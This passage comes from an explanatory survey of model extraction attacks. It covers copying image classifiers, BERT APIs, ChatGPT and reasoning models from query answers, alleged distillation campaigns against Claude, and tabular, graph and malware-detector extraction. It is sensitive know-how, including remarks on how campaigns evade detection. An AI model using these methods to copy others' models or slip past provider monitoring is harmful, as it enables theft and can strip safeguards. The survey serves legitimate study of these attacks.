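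Other researchers focused on reducing the number of queries. Wang and Luan describe QUDA, which combines reinforcement learning with a weak image generator, and DFHL-RS, which reuses earlier queries. Oliynyk and colleagues collected the following results for CIFAR-10 victim models, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Attack | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy, soft labels | Copy's accuracy, hard labels |
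|---|---|---|---|
| DFMS | 95.5% | 91.2% (8 million) | 84.5% (8 million) |
| Dual Student | 95.5% | 91.3% (20 million) | 78.7% (20 million) |
| DisGUIDE | 95.5% | 94.0% (20 million) | 87.9% (8 million) |
| QUDA | 81.7% | 70.3% (100,000) | – |

With soft labels, DisGUIDE nearly matches its victim. With hard labels, it does about as well as Truong and colleagues did with soft labels, using less than half as many queries. QUDA uses far fewer queries than the others, but its copy is much worse, and its victim was also less accurate.

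*DiMEx* (2026) attributes much of the waste in earlier attacks to a "cold start", in which an untrained generator's first queries are noise. It therefore starts with a diffusion model, an image generator already trained on a large collection of pictures. The attack searches the compact codes from which the diffusion model produces images, rather than searching pixels, and is typically limited to fewer than 100,000 queries.

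### Pictures from a public diffusion model

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues used a diffusion model more simply. They prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1, which anyone can download, with descriptions such as "swan photo" to generate 50,000 pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They kept 5,000 for validation and used up to 45,000 to query victims that returned hard labels. The table shows the fidelity of a pre-trained ResNet-18 copy to the ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch.

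| Queries | Real test images, random selection | Real test images, active learning | Held-back generated images, random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66.3% | 68.2% | 91.2% |
| 5,000 | 69.5% | 72.7% | 92.2% |
| 10,000 | 73.4% | 78.6% | 92.4% |
| 20,000 | 76.2% | 78.8% | 92.8% |
| 45,000 | 77.3% | – | 92.9% |

With active learning, 10,000 queries gave 78.6% fidelity and 78.5% accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues call this comparable to attacks that use millions of queries. It matches Dual Student's hard-label result with 1/2,000 as many queries, but is more than nine points below DisGUIDE's. Doubling the budget to 20,000 hardly helped, which suggests that more images from the same prompts would add little. Even 45,000 generated images gave a worse copy than 1,000 original images, which reached 82.5% fidelity.

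Pre-training the substitute on real photographs explains part of the difference between needing thousands of queries and needing millions. When Oliynyk and colleagues trained the small SimpleNet from scratch on 10,000 randomly selected generated pictures, its fidelity was 43.5%, compared with 73.4% for the pre-trained ResNet-18. Kariyappa and colleagues, whose attack used millions of queries, started their substitutes from random weights.

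*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) also prompts Stable Diffusion. It limits attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 victims to 5,000 hard-label queries.

### Does this attacker really have no data?

The attack is data-free only under the looser definition, which allows a generator that others trained on real images. Stable Diffusion, for example, can draw a swan because its developers trained it on real captioned pictures.

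The attacker also needs to know the task. Oliynyk and colleagues wrote prompts that named each of the ten classes. The prompt "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour, so they added 31 kinds of bird, from cassowary to nuthatch. They asked for horses in five colours, and replaced "airplane" with "plane" because "airplane" always produced the same type of aircraft in flight. They also listed things to avoid, such as extra limbs and two heads.

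An attacker who sees only class numbers can't write these prompts, but many services return class names, so a few queries may reveal some of them. Names alone may not be enough, because Oliynyk and colleagues warn that the wrong subcategories can mislead the substitute. They fairly describe their pictures as similar to in-domain data. The attacker uses knowledge of the task instead of collecting photographs.

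An attacker who prompts for a picture of a frog already has a label for it. On the held-back pictures, the victim's answer matched the intended class 91.4% of the time, so most answers only repeated what the attacker already knew. Training a substitute on the prompts' labels, without querying the victim, would show how much the other answers add, but the experiments don't include this comparison.

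The class names also make it easy to find real photographs of birds and trucks, and randomly chosen in-domain images gave a better copy than generated pictures at every query budget. Generated pictures would be more useful where real ones are hard to get, as with retina scans. But a general image generator was probably trained on few retina scans, and it would have to reproduce the small differences between grades of disease correctly. CIFAR-10 has ten everyday classes, so results on it don't show whether a generator can do this.

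### Why these attackers overrate their copies

An attacker without real images has to test the copy on generated ones, which make it look much better than it is, particularly when the attacker makes few queries. In the table above, the overestimate is 25 points with 1,000 random queries and 16 points with 45,000.

The held-back pictures come from the same generator and prompts as the queries, so they test the copy only on the kind of image it has already learned. They are also unusually easy because the prompts excluded cropped subjects, partial views and blurred backgrounds, and for most animals also close-ups and groups. Photographs of real animals often have these features.

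The attacker also can't reliably tell from generated images whether the copy is improving. Between 1,000 and 45,000 queries, fidelity rose by 11 points on real images but by less than two on generated ones. Against the pre-trained ResNet-34 victim, raising the budget from 5,000 to 20,000 random queries lowered fidelity on real images from 72.1% to 69.2%, while fidelity on generated images rose from 96.5% to 97.1%.

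Attacks that train their own generator have a similar problem. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) report that the substitute's accuracy fluctuates during the attack, possibly because the generator keeps changing the kind of image it produces. Without images from the victim's task, the attacker can't tell which version of the substitute to keep. Their method, MetaDFME, reduces the fluctuations by making the generator's output change less.

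A small set of real images would reveal the worst errors. An attacker could measure fidelity with 100 unlabelled photographs from the task domain and 100 queries. The standard error would be about four points, small enough to distinguish a fidelity of 77% from one of 93%.

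## What counts as matching data when the model reads text?

Most of the experiments described so far copied image classifiers. An attacker copying a language model is in a different position, because even a random string of words is made of words that appeared in the model's training data, whereas an image of random pixels resembles nothing a vision model was trained on.

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, 2019) tried to copy four text models built on BERT. BERT is a language model that Google trained on a large body of unlabelled text and released to the public. It turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. To adapt BERT to a task, an owner adds a small network on top, often a single layer, and trains the combined model on labelled examples.

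The attackers had none of the victims' training data. They sent either random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary or text from Wikipedia itself, and trained a fresh copy of the public BERT on the victims' answers. They usually budgeted as many queries as there were examples in the victim's training set. The last two columns of the table give the copy's accuracy, with its fidelity in brackets.

| Victim's task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim's accuracy | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
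|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% (92.8%) | 91.4% (94.9%) |
| Inference: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% (80.4%) | 77.8% (82.2%) |
| Phrase answers: which words in a paragraph answer a question? | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 (78.1) | 86.1 (86.6) |
| Yes/no questions about a paragraph | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | failed | 66.8% (72.5%) |
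| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% (84.7%) |

The scores for phrase answers are F1, which measures how much the words in two answers overlap. Krishna and colleagues estimated most of the costs from Google's prices for similar services.

"Thieves on Sesame Street" describes its copies as only slightly worse than the victims. That is fair for sentiment classification, where a copy trained on random words came within three points of the victim, but generous for natural language inference, where the gap was 9.5 points. The results for questions answered with a phrase also need qualifying, because that victim's training paragraphs came from Wikipedia. The attacker who used Wikipedia text was therefore sending in-domain paragraphs, and only the questions were nonsense.

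Yes/no questions were the hardest to copy. With random words, training failed to converge. With Wikipedia text and the normal budget, the copy was right 66.8% of the time, compared with 62.1% for always giving the more common answer. Krishna and colleagues suggest this was because a yes or no carries little information about a fairly complex task, and because the victim itself was often wrong.

Hiding the probabilities hardly protected the text classifiers. When the victims returned only hard labels for Wikipedia queries, the copies lost between 0.1 and 0.8 points of accuracy. These text tasks have only two or three classes, while the bird classifier, whose copy lost 36.8 points, has 200.

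### How many nonsense queries replace one real example?

Krishna and colleagues also varied the query budget and reported how well BERT does when it trains on only part of the original data. Together, these results give a rough estimate of how many Wikipedia queries, labeled with the victim's answers, it takes to match a given number of original examples with their true labels.

| Task | Original data, a tenth of the training set | Wikipedia text, same number | Wikipedia text, 10 times as many | Wikipedia text, 100 times as many |
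|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.4% | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Inference | 81.9% | 68.0% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| Phrase answers | 84.1 | 72.4 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| Yes/no questions | 63.3% | 62.1% | 66.8% | 70.3% |

For sentiment classification, Wikipedia sentences worked nearly as well as original ones. For questions answered with a phrase, the attacker needed somewhat more than five Wikipedia queries to replace one original example, since half the full budget gave a score of 83.8. For natural language inference, 3.9 million Wikipedia queries did not match the results from 39,000 original sentence pairs, so replacing one original pair took more than 100 Wikipedia queries.

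The inference copy probably stopped improving because its queries contained almost no paraphrases, which the task requires. Real pairs often restate an idea in different words, but the attackers made their second sentence by replacing three words of the first at random, so more queries of the same kind could not supply the missing paraphrases.

### The format of the query

The attack on the inference model depended on replacing three words. Krishna and colleagues tried several ways of building the sentence pairs. When they paired two unrelated Wikipedia sentences, the copy reached only 52.0% accuracy, even though both sentences were good English. When they took a string of random words and replaced three of them to make the second "sentence", the copy reached 76.3%.

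The victim almost never answered "follows" for sentences with no words in common. When the second sentence was a shuffled version of the first, the victim mostly answered "follows", and the copy trained on shuffled Wikipedia sentences reached 56.1%. Pairs that differed by three or four words produced a balanced mix of all three answers. As in the CIFAR-10 attacks that received too few horses, the attacker can get too few examples of one class, but in language inference the attacker solved this by changing how the two sentences were related.

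Question format also mattered when the answers were phrases. The attackers built each question by drawing words from the paragraph, putting a word such as "what" or "who" in front, and adding a question mark. Without the opening word and the question mark, the score fell from 86.1 to 81.7 for Wikipedia paragraphs and from 79.1 to 71.0 for random ones.

These attackers had no data from the task domain, but they knew the task. They knew that the inference model was built to take two related sentences and that questions usually share words with the paragraph. Someone who found an unnamed interface with two text boxes would have to discover this by trial and error.

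### Why a copy can learn from nonsense

The best-supported explanation is shared pre-training. The victim and the copy both start from BERT, so the copy already has the features the victim uses, and the attacker needs the victim's answers mainly to learn how it uses them.

Krishna and colleagues tested the explanation with QANet, a smaller question-answering network that had no such pre-training. QANet scored 79.5 with the original questions and the victim's answers, 58.9 with Wikipedia queries, and 55.9 with random words. Switching to Wikipedia queries therefore lowered its score by more than 20 points, compared with 4.5 for BERT. QANet did have ready-made lists of numbers representing individual words. Without them, it scored 54.0 with Wikipedia queries and 43.2 with random words.

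As with images, starting from a better pre-trained model helped the attacker more than starting from the same one as the victim. When a BERT victim answered Wikipedia queries, a substitute built on XLNet, a stronger language model, scored 89.2, compared with 86.1 for one built on BERT.

Krishna and colleagues trained five victim models to answer questions with phrases, varying only their random starting settings. The models' answers had an average overlap of 90.4 on real test questions, but only 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. Much of a victim's answer to a nonsense query therefore depends on its random starting settings, and an attacker can learn little about the task from it.

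The queries on which all the victims agreed seem to be the useful ones, since copies trained on them did much better than copies trained on the same number of other queries. But these queries made little sense to people. Human annotators gave the same answer as the victims on 22% to 23% of the agreed nonsense questions, compared with 77% of real ones. The annotators said they had looked for words that the question and paragraph shared, and the models may partly do the same.

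These accidents also mislead an attacker who tests a copy on leftover queries. The copy trained on Wikipedia text scored 86.6 for fidelity on real questions but only 59.2 on fresh queries like those in its training data, so an attacker who tested it on such queries would underestimate it. Attackers who used generated pictures greatly overestimated their copies.

### Random letters, random words and real sentences

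Random words are a poor equivalent of random pixels, because the smallest parts of a text are letters, not words. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran and colleagues used the same inference task and filled the attacker's query budget with strings of random letters, strings of random words, or real Wikipedia sentences.

Random letters did clearly worse than Wikipedia text or random words, much as random pixels did for images. Shafran and colleagues attribute the difference to shared vocabulary. Many common words appear in the victim's training data, in Wikipedia and in a random list of words, so the victim behaves similarly on all three, but random letters rarely form a word. This overlap also helps explain why their hybrid victims, which were meant to give false answers outside the task domain, were less effective against attacks that used real words.

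They also measured what an attacker gains from original data alone. The victim was a smaller version of BERT with 83.64% accuracy.

| Original data the attacker holds | Copy's accuracy, inference | Copy's accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77.85% | 79.21% |
| 50% | 81.94% | 92.09% |
| Victim | 83.64% | 95.54% |

A tenth of the original data gave 93% of the victim's accuracy for inference, but only 83% for CIFAR-10. Pre-training probably accounts for part of this gap, since it leaves a text model less to learn from each example. The inference figure also fits the exchange rate above. Krishna and colleagues used about 393,000 Wikipedia queries to copy the same small version of BERT and reached 75.7%, so a tenth as many original pairs did better. Their victim was trained separately, but the difference in query counts is large enough for the comparison to be useful.

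An attacker can make a rough copy of a text classifier using real words in the right format, but a close copy of a model that does a harder task still requires sentences like those in the victim model's training data.

### When the victim can do almost anything

When the victim is a chatbot such as ChatGPT, in-domain data means prompts that call on the ability the attacker wants. A chatbot accepts any text, and its owner trained it to respond sensibly to nearly all of it, so its task domain is almost as wide as its input type. But an attacker with a limited budget has to choose what to copy. A request for a birthday poem is an ordinary use of a chatbot, but it gives almost nothing to an attacker who wants its programming ability.

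The training also changes, because the victim returns a text instead of a list of class probabilities. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the prompt is $x$ and the victim's answer consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the attacker adjusts the substitute $F_A$ to reduce

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log F_A(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each term treats one of the victim's tokens as a hard label that the substitute should predict from the prompt and the answer so far. A single query that returns a 5,000-token answer therefore supplies 5,000 labels, which makes query counts for chatbots hard to compare with those for classifiers.

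In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) distinguish trying to imitate the victim on one task (local imitation) from trying to imitate everything it can do (broad imitation). They tried both on ChatGPT, using LLaMA models with 7 or 13 billion weights as substitutes.

For broad imitation, the researchers gathered answers that ChatGPT had already given to other people: about 50,000 dialogues that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. For local imitation, they chose Natural Questions, a test of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. Given samples from a set of ten questions and answers, ChatGPT wrote about 6,000 similar ones.

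| Substitute | No imitation | Broad chat data | Targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

These scores are on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31. Training on 6,000 short targeted examples closed 7 points of the larger model's 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Training on the far larger chat collection lowered both models' scores.

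Broad imitation did not improve results on tests of general knowledge and programming, yet human raters judged about 70% of the broad copies' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the most heavily trained copy also used one 81% of the time, compared with 13% for LLaMA without imitation and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT.

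Part of the contrast may come from the form of the answers. The test compares the model's answer with a short reference answer. A copy trained on chat data learns to write long replies, while one trained on the targeted examples learns to reply in a few words, so the targeted copy could gain points without learning any new facts. Gudibande and colleagues think the style of the chat data didn't match the tests. They also believe that this kind of training mostly teaches a model to draw on knowledge it already has, and conclude that weaker companies would do better to build a stronger starting model than to collect more of ChatGPT's answers.

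### A thousand problems with worked answers

Later experiments with reasoning models tested that view in a different way. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute, starting from the public 32-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on just 1,000 questions with traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They tested it on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 mathematics problems; on 500 other competition problems from the MATH dataset; and on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions.

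| Model | Training examples with traces | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| R1-distill | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

Budget forcing controls how long the model reasons. If the model tries to stop too early, the program adds the word "Wait", and the model continues. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a critique, questions how much this effect depends on distillation. It reports that models score higher with longer reasoning whether or not they have trained on another model's traces, mainly because cutting the reasoning short lowers their scores. This objection doesn't affect the second row of the table, where the traces took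 the model from 8 correct AIME problems to 15 without budget forcing.

Gemini solved 18 of the 30, so s1 came close to its source on this test. With so few problems, a difference of one or two means little, but a gain of seven is less likely to be luck, especially since scores on the two larger tests also rose.

An automatic grader found that only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the incorrect ones on purpose because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. An attacker who copies a classifier learns its errors along with its correct answers, but a flawed trace can apparently still teach a useful procedure.

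The choice of questions made a large difference. Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics. They removed badly formatted ones and those that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. When they instead chose 1,000 at random, by length alone, or by variety alone, AIME scores were about 30% lower on average. Training on all 59,000 gave no substantial improvement over the selected 1,000.

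The figure of 1,000, however, counts training examples, and the query budget was much larger. Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini answer all 59,029 questions, then used the length of its traces to choose the 1,000. Their selection reduced training time but saved few if any queries. The active-learning methods for images, by contrast, choose photographs before sending them to the model.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, got similar results with 817 problems selected from tens of millions. Their model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. They emphasise that an earlier fine-tuned model had scored only 6.5% on AIME with about a hundred times as much training data. That comparison probably overstates the gain, since Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 26.7% with no traces.

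The LIMO and s1 datasets are also larger than their example counts suggest. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an average of 7,126 tokens per example in LIMO and 5,058 in s1, which comes to about 5.8 million and 5.1 million tokens in total. The broad chat data of Gudibande and colleagues had 150 million tokens, so the later experiments achieved much more with less data. LIMO is weaker evidence about theft than s1, because its solutions came from several sources, including official solutions and the public model QwQ-32B.

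### What the student already knew

Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation added little ability, while the later groups found that it added a great deal, but both explain their results by what the model learned in pre-training. Ye and colleagues argue that a few hundred examples are enough only if the model has already learned the relevant mathematics in pre-training, and that the examples then show it how to use that knowledge. They point out that the developers of Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, twice the total used for Llama 2.

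The student models changed more than the method did. LLaMA in 2023 lacked much of ChatGPT's factual knowledge, and no manageable number of answers could supply it. Qwen2.5-32B already solved 84% of the MATH problems before it was trained on any traces from Gemini. Similarly, with images, a strong pre-trained substitute needed far fewer queries than one trained from scratch.

A second difference is that the traces were in-domain, because each one showed the victim using the ability that the tests measured. The chat dialogues ranged from brainstorming to programming, with little of any one task. Neither study compared chat with hard problems on the same student while changing only the prompts, so their results don't separate the effect of matching data from that of a better student. The comparisons within each study still suggest that matching helps, since targeted questions beat chat for LLaMA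 and selected problems beat random ones for Qwen.

Training data doesn't have to match the subject of the task exactly. Training on the s1 questions, which were mostly mathematics, raised the score on science questions by 7.6 points. Ye and colleagues report an average gain of 40.5 points across ten benchmarks, some of them unlike the training problems. Procedures such as checking one's work apparently carry over between subjects more easily than facts do.

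The AIME results also suggest that a small training set has limits. Bespoke-32B trained on 17 times as many examples as s1, and R1-distill on 800 times as many, and both scored higher. They learned from DeepSeek's R1, which is stronger than the Gemini model, so the number of examples may explain only part of their lead.

### Allegations by the laboratories

Companies that sell access to language models say competitors already copy these models on a large scale. In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House Select Committee on China accusing DeepSeek and others of distilling its models, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). OpenAI had made such accusations before without explaining them in detail, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*.

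Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for each company.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
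|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against set criteria, answering politically sensitive questions in ways that satisfy censors |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with software tools, programming, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming and multi-step tasks with software tools |

If the allegations are true, the companies chose prompts much as an attacker guided by the experiments would, without trying to cover everything Claude can do. Tom's Hardware describes the prompts as repetitive and tightly focused on particular abilities, and reports Anthropic's claim that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

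Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns partly by the volume and focus of their prompts, so this evidence may overrepresent narrowly targeted ones. A competitor who sent varied prompts at a modest rate would be harder to notice.

Some of the exchanges also served a purpose other than imitation. DeepSeek allegedly prompted Claude to grade answers, which produced scores that could guide another model's training, rather than text for it to copy. The in-domain data in that case would be answers to grade, which a developer can produce with its own model.

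Further allegations followed in September 2026. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report, says that Anthropic named seven companies and attributed 151 million exchanges aimed at Claude's reasoning traces to Alibaba alone. That would be more than nine times the February total, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence for so large a figure.

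Anthropic also claimed that Chinese laboratories had passed their customers' prompts to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). Such prompts would make excellent queries for a company that wants a competing chatbot, because they are what its customers ask.

In the same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say these companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy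 and say DeepSeek targeted reasoning, among other abilities, to train its R1 and V3 models.

Outsiders would find the numbers hard to check. Anthropic based its February attributions on internet addresses, request metadata, technical traces of the infrastructure and reports from industry partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Most of that evidence is in Anthropic's own records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, which is another reason to want independent confirmation. The agencies' advisory makes the accusation more credible, but its summary doesn't include the number of exchanges for any single company.

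Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with, for example, biological weapons. Gudibande and colleagues found that their broad copies of ChatGPT did inherit some of its caution, and produced less toxic text the more they trained on its answers. Both could be right, because shared chat dialogues include refusals, which a copy can learn, while millions of programming tasks would contain very few.

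The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the accused companies gained. DeepSeek allegedly had by far the fewest of the three, at 150,000, but that is still about two and a half times as many as Muennighoff and colleagues needed to build s1. Whether 13 million exchanges about programming would improve a model much more than 150,000 depends on how varied the tasks were and what the model could already do.

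## Where can attackers get suitable data, and does it save them money?

An attacker copying a language model can download all the text they need. Everyday photographs are almost as plentiful, but many models take inputs that are rarely published, such as hospital scans or a bank's customer records.

### Photographs and medical scans

An attacker who wants to copy the bird classifier can collect pictures of birds from the web. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore consider in-domain attacks potentially the most threatening kind, although only 18% of the 44 papers they list in *Attackers Can Do Better* used in-domain images.

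Truong and colleagues point out that the attacker's examples of each class may still look different from the victim's. The attacker's birds might mostly be in winter plumage, for instance.

Medical scans have the same format as ordinary photographs, so a retina model accepts pictures of cars and dogs, but copies of the model made with those pictures were poor. The attacker therefore needs scans, which are much harder to find than photographs of birds. Public collections exist for some diseases. The retina scans in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* came from a dataset that Orekondy and colleagues had already used, so an attacker with the same target could probably get it too. For a rare disease, the only scans may be in the hospitals that treat it.

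### Tables of records

Many commercial models take table rows as input. A credit model, for instance, uses values such as a customer's age, income and number of late payments to predict whether the customer will repay a loan. Each company chooses its own columns, so there is no general public collection like ImageNet for tables, and a row from a hospital's records doesn't fit a bank's model. An attacker who matches the input type must already have the right columns, which is a large step towards matching the task domain.

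For some tasks, similar data is public. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), a study of attacks that alter table records to fool a model, mentions using one bank's public credit-scoring data against another bank's model. This data would be in-domain, but the approach works only if the two banks record roughly the same information.

An attacker with no records may still find statistics about them. In some countries, average incomes are public, as are average heights and weights for each age group and sex. Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues (2021), in *First to Possess His Statistics*, built an attack called TEMPEST on such figures:

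1. For each column, the attacker looks up the mean and variance, or the minimum and maximum.
2. The attacker draws random values from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, or evenly between the minimum and maximum, and assembles them into rows.
3. The attacker sends the rows to the victim and trains a substitute on the answers.

This also avoids a problem with scaling. Owners usually rescale their data before training, and earlier data-free attacks assumed that the attacker could send values already scaled the same way. That is reasonable for images, whose pixel values always run from 0 to 255, but heights and blood pressures have different ranges. TEMPEST sends unscaled values, which the victim's system then scales.

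On four public datasets with 9 to 279 columns, TEMPEST copied models about as well as an older attack that started with some of the victim's training records, usually ten per class. On all four, TEMPEST made better copies when it used the mean and variance than when it used the minimum and maximum.

These tests made the attack easier than it would be with national averages, because the statistics came from a fifth of the same dataset. For columns that hold categories, Tasumi and colleagues also drew values from real records. Drawing each column separately can produce absurd rows, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. After another test on medical diagnosis, the researchers concluded that the attack could work in practice if enough statistics are available for every class. An attacker would need, for example, the average blood pressure of people with the disease and of people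 without it.

Attacks that train a generator may not carry over from images to tables, according to *TabKD* (2026), partly because table columns differ so much from one another. Another reason is that many table models consist of decision trees, whose outputs change only when a value crosses a cut-off. The tiny input changes that attackers use to estimate a gradient would therefore reveal nothing, as with hard labels.

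### A few real records

Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, gave their attacker one to five real records per class and a budget of 100 to 1,000 queries. The victims returned soft labels. The attack, also called CUTPURSE, makes new rows out of the few it has:

1. The attacker calculates the quartiles of each numerical column, the three values that divide its records into four equal groups.
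2. The attacker combines or alters records to make varied new rows, and discards any that are too far from the real ones.
3. The attacker takes two records that the victim puts in different classes and queries points between them, halving the distance eight times to find where the answer changes.
4. The remaining queries change one column at a time to a value just above or below a quartile.

The table gives the average fidelity over five types of victim model, including logistic regression and decision trees. The simple attack starts from the same records but only changes randomly chosen columns by a fixed step.

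| Task | Columns | Classes | Query budget | Simple attack | CUTPURSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 7 | 17 | 1,000 | 50.9% | 82.3% |
| Handwritten digits, as pen positions | 16 | 10 | 1,000 | 52.9% | 72.4% |
| Breast tumours | 30 | 2 | 100 | 72.3% | 79.3% |
| Incomes | 11 | 2 | 1,000 | 79.5% | 84.3% |
| Nursery-school applications | 8 | 3 | 1,000 | 84.9% | 85.4% |
| Mushrooms | 21 | 2 | 1,000 | 72.2% | 76.8% |

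CUTPURSE helped most when the columns were numerical. The nursery and mushroom tables contain only categories, for which quartiles mean little.

Knowing roughly how the values are distributed helped the attack a lot, and a few records were enough to learn this. Some services explain their answers with a tool called LIME, which discloses the quartiles of the data it uses. Using these quartiles raised the simple attack's fidelity by up to 41 percentage points. Magara and colleagues found that quartiles calculated from the attacker's own records worked about equally well. For one crop model, a single record per class was enough.

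An attacker who has no records for some classes does much worse. In a test on crops and digits with a simpler version of the attack, removing about a third of the classes from the attacker's records lowered fidelity by 11 points on average, and removing about 60% of the classes lowered it by 27 points.

CUTPURSE's success depends on favourable conditions. The attacker's records came from the same dataset as the victim's training records, so they count as original data under the looser definition. In the main comparison, the attacker calculated the quartiles from a tenth of the whole dataset, which is far more than a few records. The substitute was always the same type of model as the victim. An attacker with another bank's records would probably do worse. Magara and colleagues do not extend their results to neural networks.

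### Graphs

A graph consists of items, called nodes, and the links between them, such as research papers and their citations. Many public graphs include text for each node, so attackers have more choice of data with graphs than with tables.

In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked GraphCLIP, a model pre-trained on five public graphs. Three contain research papers, one contains products for sale, and one comes from a social network. GraphCLIP can classify the nodes of new graphs using written descriptions of the classes. For each node, it returns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the node. The attacker trains a substitute to return the same numbers.

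In one test, the attacker didn't know which five graphs the victim was trained on and used three other public graphs, two of products and one of research papers. Together, these had about a tenth as many nodes as the victim's five. The table compares this attacker's fidelity with that of an attacker who had the victim's graphs, first averaged over seven test graphs and then on the only one from a social network.

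| Weights in substitute | Average, victim's five graphs | Average, three other graphs | Social network, victim's five graphs | Social network, three other graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1 million | 85.8% | 82.8% | 93.8% | 86.3% |
| 2.9 million | 83.0% | 78.6% | 83.0% | 68.6% |
| 1.0 million | 80.2% | 67.8% | 81.3% | 48.6% |

With the largest substitute graph, fidelity fell by only three points on average, which supports Xu and colleagues' conclusion that hiding the training graphs won't prevent theft. But none of the three substitutes came from a social network, and with each of them fidelity fell most on the social network. An attacker doesn't need the victim's own data, but still needs some data from each subject the copy has to handle.

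Having part of the victim's own training data did not guarantee a good match. With 1,000 queries from a graph of medical papers, one of GraphCLIP's five training graphs, the middle-sized substitute reached 64.3% fidelity on three computer science test graphs. The same substitute reached 73.2% with only 100 queries from another training graph, which contains scientific preprints. Xu and colleagues suggest that similarity to the test graphs matters more than whether the victim trained on the data. So an attacker copying a model that covers many subjects should choose data that matches the copy's intended use.

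Some graphs are private, such as a bank's record of payments between customers. Xu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the details of only a small share of the nodes, perhaps from controlling a few accounts, and fills in the rest by averaging the details of neighbouring nodes. The largest substitute model then reached 90.4% fidelity on average, higher than with the complete graphs. Averaging should work only when linked nodes resemble each other.

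These attackers received embeddings, which contain much more information than a class label. A service that returned only labels would probably be harder to copy with mismatched graphs.

### Malware and fraud detectors

A security detector separates hostile inputs from harmless ones. Harmless inputs are easy to collect, and hostile ones are easier to find than one might expect, at least for malware. *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers* (2020) cites a download site for free software and a public archive of malware. The public EMBER dataset describes 1.1 million Windows programs. In *Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery* (2021), the substitute trained on 199,800 of these programs, half of them malicious, and the victim trained on another 599,718.

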